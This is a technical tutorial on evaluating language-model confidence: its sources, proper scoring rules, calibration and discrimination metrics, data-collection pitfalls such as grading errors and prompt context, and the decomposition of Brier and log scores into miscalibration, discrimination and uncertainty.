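# Diagnosing miscalibration in language model confidence by decomposing proper scores

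## Confidence, calibration and discrimination in language models

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Systems built on these models answer questions, write code and carry out tasks, but some of their output is wrong. *Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 read as the probability that a given answer is correct. Good confidence estimates can help a user decide which answers to check, and an automated system can use them to decide when to stop and call a person.

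A model's confidence scores can be bad in two ways. They can have poor *calibration*, meaning that they don't match how often the answers are right, as when answers with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones have poor *discrimination*. Developers publish little about either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration figures.

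### Four sources of confidence

A model asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" might correctly answer "Thomas Jefferson". There are four common ways to assign a confidence to that answer. The sampled answers under the fourth come from a published example, and the other numbers are invented.

*Verbalized confidence* is the simplest way to get a confidence score. The user prompts the model for an answer and a probability, and the model writes a number such as "0.9" after its answer. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 17 such prompts on 11 models. Depending on the prompt, the model had to give its confidence as a percentage, a decimal, a letter from A to E, or a phrase from "very high" to "very low". The quality of the scores depended strongly on the prompt's wording.

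*Token-level confidence* comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. If the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.50 and then gives "Jefferson" 0.98, the whole answer has probability 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. Long answers multiply many such factors, so they get low probabilities whether or not they are correct. A common correction, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) adopts, is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here √0.49 = 0.70. Both measures describe the wording of an answer more than the claim it makes. "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are as correct as "Thomas Jefferson", but the model divides its probability among all three.

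*P(True)* avoids the phrasing problem by asking the model a second question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and that answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to (A) is its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, their models gave P(True) values close to 0.5 for typical answers and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration.

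*Sampling agreement* needs no access to probabilities. The evaluator asks the same question several times and uses the share of samples that give an answer as the confidence in it. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues' paper, five sampled answers to the third-president question are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Two of the five are Jefferson, so the confidence in that answer is 0.4. Longer answers must first be grouped by meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second model that judges whether two answers entail each other.

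So the same correct answer can have a confidence of 0.9, 0.49, 0.70, 0.80 or 0.4, depending on the source. The definitions don't single out any of these as the real confidence. Each is a forecast of the same event, and we can only tell which forecasts are good by comparing them with outcomes over many questions. The result for one source also doesn't carry over to another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

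### Scores for probabilities

Write $c_i$ for the confidence on item $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* over $n$ items is the mean squared difference,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The *log score* is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened,

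$$\mathrm{LS}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

Under the log score, a confidence of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Total confidence in a wrong answer receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score but an infinite penalty under the log score.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that the expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true one. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let the true chance of a correct answer be $p$ and the reported confidence $q$. The expected score is

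$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't contain $q$, and the first is zero only at $q=p$, so overstating or understating confidence increases the average penalty. Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference $|c_i-y_i|$ and the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. Using this penalty would therefore reward overconfidence.

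Calibration has its own definition, apart from any score. Confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers that get confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct. To check this, evaluators usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence, one point per bin. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, points above it underconfidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

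$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and mean confidence.

The usual summary of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them does not change it.

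### Two forecasters with the same accuracy

Suppose two forecasters each state their confidence in each of ten answers, seven right and three wrong. The first reports 0.7 every time. The second reports 0.99 on each right answer and 0.90 on each wrong one.

| | Always 0.7 | 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.243 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.698 |
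| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.210. All ten answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is zero. Every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

For the second, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.90² ≈ 0.243, nearly all of it from the three wrong answers. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. With the two confidence values in separate bins, ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would give 0.263, because ECE depends on where the bins fall. AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one.

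The first forecaster does better on Brier score, log score and ECE, even though its confidence contains no information about which answers to trust. The second forecaster's confidence identifies every error but is mislabelled. Changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 would reduce its Brier score to zero, whereas relabelling the first forecaster's constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The psychologist J. Frank Yates described this case in *External Correspondence* (1982), a review of how to analyse probability forecasts. A forecaster who gives one value whenever the event happens and another whenever it doesn't has perfect foresight, and can score badly only because the values are mislabelled.

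Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That seems right for a user who takes a displayed "90%" at face value, but wrong for an operator with a few hundred labelled answers. The operator can use those answers to refit the confidence scale (*recalibration*), but refitting can't add information that the confidence scores lack.

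The difference between the two forecasters matters for *abstention*, or declining to answer. A system that answers only when the second forecaster's confidence exceeds 0.95 answers seven questions, all correctly, for a *coverage* (the share of items answered) of 70%. With the first forecaster, the system answers either every question or none, whatever the threshold. Many benchmarks give a model no reason to abstain because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

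### Base models and post-training

The source of a model's confidence depends partly on how its developers trained it. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, to John McCain and to an act on internet gambling.

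*Post-training* turns such a model into one that answers questions, usually in several stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on examples of good responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers. Developers fit a reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a check that a program can run, such as whether a final answer in mathematics is correct.

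Each stage's objective affects the model's confidence. Text prediction minimizes the log score of the next token, a proper score, so a base model's training directly penalizes inaccurate token probabilities. SFT keeps that objective on a narrower set of texts. Training on human preferences or pass/fail checks rewards the answer, but not the accuracy of the probability behind it unless someone adds a term for that. This is a reason to expect miscalibration, but it doesn't show that miscalibration occurs. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the best-known evidence that RLHF can harm calibration.

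### From rain forecasts to language models

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters in his day could improve their marks by predicting something other than what they expected, and he wanted a score that would remove that incentive. His worked example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts score 0.19, while giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time scores 0.42. Brier summed the squared errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice what the formula above gives. Halving 0.42 gives 0.21, the same score as the forecaster who always reports 0.7.

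Brier also examined a longer series of 85 forecasts. Rain followed only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. He added that agreement between stated and observed frequencies was not enough. How often the forecasts fall in each category also matters, since those near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful.

By Yates's account, Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to split the score into two parts, in 1963. One part measures the gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, and the other measures how mixed the outcomes are within each forecast value. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the second part into the variability of the events themselves and the improvement the forecaster achieves by telling them apart. The three resulting terms are *reliability* (miscalibration), *resolution* (discrimination) and *uncertainty*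 (outcome uncertainty).

Yates shows that a forecaster can get a better Brier score because of the base rate rather than better judgment. Diagnostician A has a Brier score of 0.13 and Diagnostician B has one of 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's. Always reporting the base rate would have scored 0.09 for A's patients and about 0.25 for B's, so A did worse than that simple rule and B did slightly better.

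Later work extended the method beyond the Brier score and beyond weather forecasting. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, credits Jochen Bröcker with proving that every proper score splits into the same three kinds of term. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) observes that a score works the same way whether a person or a machine produced the probability. Meteorologists had already applied the scores they used for human experts to numerical models.

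Researchers now apply the same decomposition to language models. Yang, Tsai and Yamada reported Murphy's three terms in an appendix and found that resolution was generally low, because most of their models stated confidence within a narrow range. Newer papers rely more on the decomposition. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbalized confidence, agreement among samples and a signal from the model's internal activations. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which were not statistically distinguishable, yet sampling agreement had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence. These pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

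A second case looks even more like the forecaster who always reports 0.7. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) examines which scores can be used to decide safely whether a model's output can skip human review. Three methods tied for the lowest ECE, 0.07. Two of them prompt a model for a score, and their reliability error was low because their scores clustered near the overall accuracy.

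The terminology is not settled. The reliability term measures unreliability, so a high value is bad. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for whether confidence puts items in the right order, which is discrimination. Resolution and AUROC are not quite the same either, because resolution ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. A forecaster who reports 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one gets the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0.

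## Collecting confidence and correctness data

The Brier score, the log score, ECE and AUROC are all computed from a list of answers, each with a confidence and a label of correct or incorrect. Choices made in collecting this data can change a score by as much as the difference between two methods. An evaluator who overlooks these choices may blame the model for a fault in the prompt or the grading.

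### Which answer the confidence refers to

A language model can answer the same question differently each time it runs, so a confidence of 0.7 is ambiguous. It could be the probability that one particular answer is correct, or the share of the model's answers to that question that would be correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these targets *response calibration* and *capability calibration*, and show how their Brier scores differ. Suppose the model gets a question right in a share $\mu$ of samples, and its confidence is $s$. Averaged over samples, the Brier score against single answers is

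$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-y)^2\bigr]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The first term on the right is the score against the capability target. A confidence of 0.7 on a question the model gets right 70% of the time scores 0 against that target but averages 0.21 against single answers, so scores against the two targets can't be compared. Deciding whether to show a user one answer requires the response target, while deciding how many times to sample a question requires the capability target.

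When a model is asked for its confidence affects what it can assess. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model asked before reasoning can only estimate whether it will solve the question. Afterwards, it can judge the answer it has written. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for a probability both before and after answering, on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Confidence given after answering was usually better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. Most gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics. On logic questions, however, the two closed models had higher AUROC when they gave their confidence before answering.

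Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a test set. This selection should leave AUROC roughly unchanged, but it changes accuracy and therefore ECE, so the ECE figures don't apply to the original datasets.

Many evaluators instead ask for the answer and the confidence in one reply. This saves a second call, and the model still states its confidence after its answer if the prompt specifies that order.

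### The scale and the few values models use

Most prompts for verbalized confidence ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use few of the values in that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

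Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. It improved their main measure of discrimination for every model and reduced GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05. However, those ECE figures use equal-width bins, which work badly when most replies share a few values. With bins holding equal numbers of answers, moving from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale reduced ECE on the general-knowledge questions only from 0.051 to 0.048 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.078 to 0.075 for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the apparent calibration improvement in these two cases came from the binning.

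Unusual scales cause other problems. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, the six models' replies still clustered near the top of the scale, and discrimination fell for every model. A reply of 90 converts to a probability of 0.90 on the ordinary scale but (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on this one, so a model that writes 90 regardless of the scale will look less overconfident. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the permitted range.

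Having few distinct confidence values also limits an operator's choice of rejection thresholds. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review excerpts as positive or negative. The model used eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

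This sparsity can also reverse a ranking of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of labels rejected. Much code joins the points of that curve with straight lines, but steps are correct, because an operator can't choose a threshold between two values when no reply falls there. With areas averaged over four datasets, sampling agreement from four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

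Their remedy computes confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible digit. Suppose the model's first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and its second is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The weighted confidence is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5%, whatever number the model wrote. With this method, Qwen3-32B produced at least 630 distinct confidence values per dataset, and operators could reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by rejecting only 28.1% of them. The finer scale gave operators more thresholds to choose from, but it did not correct the model's overconfidence. Average ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

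### How token probabilities are read

Token-level confidence requires a rule for combining token probabilities. An evaluator can use the probability of the whole sequence, its length-normalised version (the geometric mean), or the probability of the first token alone. The first-token rule suits multiple-choice letters, but it can mix up answers that are names, since "Thomas" begins both "Thomas Jefferson" and "Thomas Paine".

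The text before the answer matters more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this in 20 settings, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Each model gave a short guess and a probability in one reply. They then held the answer, its verbalized confidence and its grade fixed, and changed how they measured the token-level confidence. One version put the answer after a bare question, and another put it after the prompt that had produced it.

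Verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in both contexts. Token-level AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 in the generating prompt, and it was higher in the generating prompt in all 20 settings. Verbalized confidence therefore appears to discriminate better than token-level confidence after the bare question, but worse in the generating prompt. Under AUROC, the better method changed between contexts in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only reversals that the 95% intervals supported in both contexts. The count was also 8 under ECE.

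Average ECE for the token-level confidence was almost the same in the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308), but confidence was usually too low after the bare question and too high in the generating prompt. Mean confidence after the bare question was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. In the generating prompt, mean confidence was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20.

The table compares this effect with the effects of the other choices Kim and Kang varied. Each figure is the average change in the gap between the verbalized and token-level scores. For scale, the average absolute gap with the bare question was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC.

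| Choice varied | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Grading rule, bare question | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Grading rule, generating prompt | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| First token or length-normalised, bare question | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| First token or length-normalised, generating prompt | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Method of estimating ECE | 0.027 or less | does not apply |

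Most of the shift came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which raised token-level AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well didn't raise it further. This is probably because after a bare question the model may be about to write a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer depends on style as well as correctness. Selection also contributes, because the model chose its answer in the generating prompt, so that answer gets a high probability there.

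The shift was at least as large in four bigger models (up to 72 billion parameters) and smaller in base models. On multiple-choice questions, the shift was small for four of the five main models, and the method with the better AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

They also reviewed twelve published studies containing fifteen comparisons of verbalized with probability-based confidence. Eleven comparisons specified the context in which the probability was measured. Six of those used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. Conflicting conclusions in this literature may therefore partly reflect different prompts.

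For a system that scores its own answers, it makes sense to collect confidence in the context of the prompt that produces those answers. If the prompt later changes, any recalibration needs to be refitted. When Kim and Kang fitted one type of recalibration in one of two contexts and applied it in the other, the Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 worse than when the recalibration was fitted in the context where it was applied.

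### Answers presented as the model's own

Chat models receive text divided into user turns and model turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model for its confidence in that answer. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

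Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. The pattern was the same for GPT-5.2, with confidence differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

Two features of the design make these numbers harder to interpret. First, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and most were not what the model would have chosen. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Second, one prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".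 The effect was still 7.5 to 19.6 points on an open-ended version of MMLU, which has no listed options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. This may well reduce overconfidence, but ECE, the Brier score and average confidence aren't enough to determine whether it improves discrimination.

### Reworded prompts and reworded answers

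Confidence should usually change with the meaning of the answer, but it should not change with wording alone. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested both properties in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), using ten confidence methods, 11 models and four question-answering datasets. They wrote ten versions of the instruction and, for each question, measured how much confidence varied among prompts that led to equivalent answers. They also sampled ten answers per question under one prompt and used GPT-4o to decide which answers meant the same thing.

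Verbalized confidence varied little when prompts were reworded. Its standard deviation averaged about 0.01 on science questions and 0.02 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. But it also varied little when the meaning of the answer changed. Answers with different meanings differed in confidence by only 0.03 more than equivalent answers on the science questions and 0.07 more on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). Steadiness alone therefore doesn't show that a model is assessing its answers, because a model that writes 95% nearly every time is also steady.

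Xia and colleagues showed with a simulation that the usual metrics can miss a forecaster's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Their simulated forecaster received the difficulty of each question but not the answer, yet it achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

The small effect of rewording is compatible with Kim and Kang's large one because rewording is a much milder test. All ten instructions here told the model to give only a brief answer, and they used synonyms for "answer the question". Kim and Kang found their large effect when they added that kind of instruction to a bare question.

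Kim and Kang also gave their models answers to rate, and the wording of an answer had a large effect on its rating. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with several accepted spellings per answer, the models gave the main form of a correct answer 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more than another model's plausible wrong one. When Kim and Kang used the first alternative as the correct answer on TriviaQA, the models gave the wrong answers slightly more confidence. An evaluator who supplies answers should therefore store the exact string of each one.

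### Errors in grading

Open-ended answers need a grader, which is usually a program. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% relied on automated grading. Of those that did, only 23% checked the grader against human judgments.

Even a low rate of grading errors matters when a model's confidence is high. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to 1,000 answers and is perfectly calibrated, so 980 are right and 20 are wrong. The grader marks 5% of the right answers wrong, perhaps because they use a name missing from the answer key, and makes no other mistakes. It therefore marks 931 answers right and 69 wrong, including 49 that are actually right. Measured accuracy is 93.1%, so the model appears overconfident by 4.9 points, and its Brier score rises from 0.020 to 0.067.

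In general, if the grader marks a share $a$ of right answers wrong and a share $b$ of wrong answers right, a true accuracy of $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{measured}}=(1-a)\,p+b\,(1-p).$$

If the grader's error rates are $a=b=0.05$, a calibrated model's answers at 98% confidence appear to be 93.2% correct, and those at 10% confidence appear to be 14% correct. The grader's errors therefore make the reliability diagram show overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom. Recalibrating on these labels would make the system report about 93% confidence when it should report 98%. The easiest safeguard is to have a person check the high-confidence answers marked wrong, since there are few of them and many may be grading mistakes.

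Grading errors also lower measured discrimination. Suppose sampling agreement has an AUROC of 0.90 on the same 1,000 answers, and the grader's mistakes are unrelated to it. Of the 69 answers marked wrong, 49 are actually right, and sampling agreement ranks these below answers marked right only half the time. Measured AUROC therefore falls to (20/69) × 0.90 + (49/69) × 0.50 = 0.62. A useless signal would stay at 0.50, so the good signal's measured advantage over it shrinks from 0.40 to 0.12.

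Ilia and Aziz found this pattern when they compared seven confidence signals on 300 questions and four open models, using human grades as the standard. On trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best signal was the share of sampled answers that didn't contradict the model's answer. It ranked 1.5 on average under the more accurate automated graders and about 6 under the others. Random grading mistakes alone would shrink the differences between signals but reorder them only by chance, so a change this large suggests that the mistakes are related to confidence. One known link is answer length, which affects some confidence signals and some graders.

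The direction of the bias depends on the grader and the signal. When Kim and Kang required exact matches instead of accepting answers that contained the reference, accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on the three datasets in this test. When the prompt contained only the question, token-level confidence was mostly below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it. The stricter rule therefore made the token-level method look better calibrated in all 15 settings. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher could improve a chosen method's ranking just by selecting a favourable grader.

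### Missing replies and unequal item sets

Some replies contain no usable confidence, and evaluators often drop them. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8% of replies gave a range or a non-integer when the prompt didn't require a whole number. Kim and Kang lost about 10% of Ministral-3-8B's replies on one dataset, where long answers often reached the length limit before the model wrote a probability. They lost far more replies from some base models, and could use only 12% from one, compared with 97% from another. A comparison of base and post-trained models could therefore score them on very different sets of questions.

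Dropped replies can make identical confidence signals appear to differ in calibration. Suppose a model answers 90% of 800 easy questions and 40% of 200 hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Two confidence signals that report 0.80 on every question are then both calibrated on average. But if the second signal is missing for half the hard questions, accuracy on the remaining 900 is 760/900 = 84.4%, and that signal appears underconfident by 4.4 points.

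Comparing signals only on questions where both are present removes this difference. Those questions may not be representative, so the evaluator should also report how many questions were excluded and, where grades exist, the accuracy on them. Replacing missing values with 0 or 0.5 is worse, because the model never made those forecasts. An "I don't know" needs its own code, since it is neither a parsing failure nor a wrong answer.

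### What to record for each item

Kim and Kang's reporting checklist covers comparisons between verbalized and token-level confidence, and the table below extends it to the other choices. It is best to keep one row for each pair of answer and confidence signal, with the raw text and individual token probabilities, so that the evaluator can change a parser, grader or token rule without rerunning the model.

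| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Item | Question identifier, dataset version, topic and answer format |
| Model run | Exact model version, sampling settings, length limit and run number |
| Generating prompt | Full text, including system instructions and the chat format |
| Answer | Raw reply and the exact string extracted from it |
| Target | This answer, or the model's expected accuracy on the question |
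| Confidence request | Full prompt; before, with or after the answer; whose turn holds the answer |
| Confidence value | Signal type, raw value, scale and converted probability |
| Token data | Log probability of each answer token, the text before the answer and the combining rule |
| Samples | Every sampled answer and the rule for grouping them |
| Grade | Label, reference answers, grading rule or grader version, and any human check |
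| Status | Usable, missing, out of range, cut off or abstained |

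## Splitting a proper score into its parts

The Brier score is a single average computed from the confidence and grade of every answer. An evaluator can split it into miscalibration, discrimination and outcome uncertainty with a few lines of algebra if confidence takes only a few distinct values, as verbalized confidence usually does.

### The Brier score, step by step

Suppose confidence takes the values $c_1,\dots,c_K$. A share $w_k$ of the answers gets confidence $c_k$, and a fraction $\bar y_k$ of those are correct. Overall accuracy is $\bar y=\sum_k w_k\bar y_k$.

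Start with the answers at one confidence value. For each of them, the error is the gap between the confidence and the group's accuracy, plus the gap between that accuracy and the outcome:

$$c_k-y_i=(c_k-\bar y_k)+(\bar y_k-y_i).$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(c_k-\bar y_k)(\bar y_k-y_i)$. The first bracket is the same for every answer in the group, and the second averages to zero because deviations from a mean always do, so the cross term vanishes on average. Since $y_i$ is either 0 or 1, the average of $(\bar y_k-y_i)^2$ is $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$. Averaging over all the groups gives Sanders's two-part split:

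$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k w_k(c_k-\bar y_k)^2+\sum_k w_k\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k).$$

Murphy's step splits the second sum. The group accuracies average to $\bar y$, and the average of their squares exceeds $\bar y^2$ by their variance, so

$$\sum_k w_k\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)=\bar y(1-\bar y)-\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2.$$

Putting this back gives the full decomposition:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

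Only the first term depends on the size of the stated confidence. The second term, discrimination, uses confidence only to sort the answers into groups. It is zero when every group has the same accuracy, and it reaches its maximum, the outcome uncertainty, when the answers in each group are all right or all wrong.

The three terms are 0 − 0 + 0.210 for the forecaster who reports 0.7 on all ten answers, and 0.243 − 0.210 + 0.210 for the one who reports 0.99 on right answers and 0.90 on wrong ones. The second forecaster's discrimination cancels the outcome uncertainty, so the whole Brier score is miscalibration.

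The identity is only approximate if the evaluator bins nearby confidence values and uses each bin's average. The missing amount is the variance of confidence within the bins, minus twice the covariance of confidence and correctness within them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the verbalized confidence of reasoning models with a probe, a small model that predicts correctness from their internal activations. With ten equal-width bins, the sum of the three terms matched the probe's Brier score to within 0.001 but differed from the Brier score of verbalized confidence by 0.003 to 0.006, because verbalized values varied more within a bin.

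### The same split for any proper score

The three parts also have a definition that doesn't depend on squared errors. Score three forecasts on the same answers: the stated confidence, the recalibrated confidence (which replaces each $c_k$ with $\bar y_k$) and the base rate $\bar y$ for every answer. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, defines the parts as differences between these average scores:

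$$\text{miscalibration}=\bar S_{\text{stated}}-\bar S_{\text{recalibrated}}$$
$$\text{discrimination}=\bar S_{\text{base rate}}-\bar S_{\text{recalibrated}}$$
$$\text{outcome uncertainty}=\bar S_{\text{base rate}}$$

Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals $\bar S_{\text{stated}}$ for any score. If the score is proper, miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative, because no single confidence value scores better on a group of answers than the group's own accuracy. Miscalibration is therefore how much the average score would fall if each stated confidence were replaced with its group's accuracy. Discrimination is how much lower the average score is with the group accuracies than with the overall accuracy used for every answer. This decomposition also works for token probabilities, which rarely repeat, if the evaluator can estimate the recalibrated values, for example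 with a fitted curve.

For the log score, the average penalty in group $k$ is $-\bar y_k\ln c_k-(1-\bar y_k)\ln(1-c_k)$. Replacing $c_k$ with $\bar y_k$ turns this into the *entropy* of the group's outcomes,

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

evaluated at $p=\bar y_k$. The saving is the *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

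It is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. The whole split is

$$\mathrm{LS}=\sum_k w_k D(\bar y_k\|c_k)-\sum_k w_k D(\bar y_k\|\bar y)+H(\bar y).$$

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* derives this as one case of a general rule. Every strictly proper score has its own divergence and entropy, which for the Brier score are the squared difference and $p(1-p)$. In *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019) set out both versions for the event of interest here, that the model's answer is correct. Under the log score, discrimination is also the *mutual information* between confidence and correctness, which is how much, on average, learning the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

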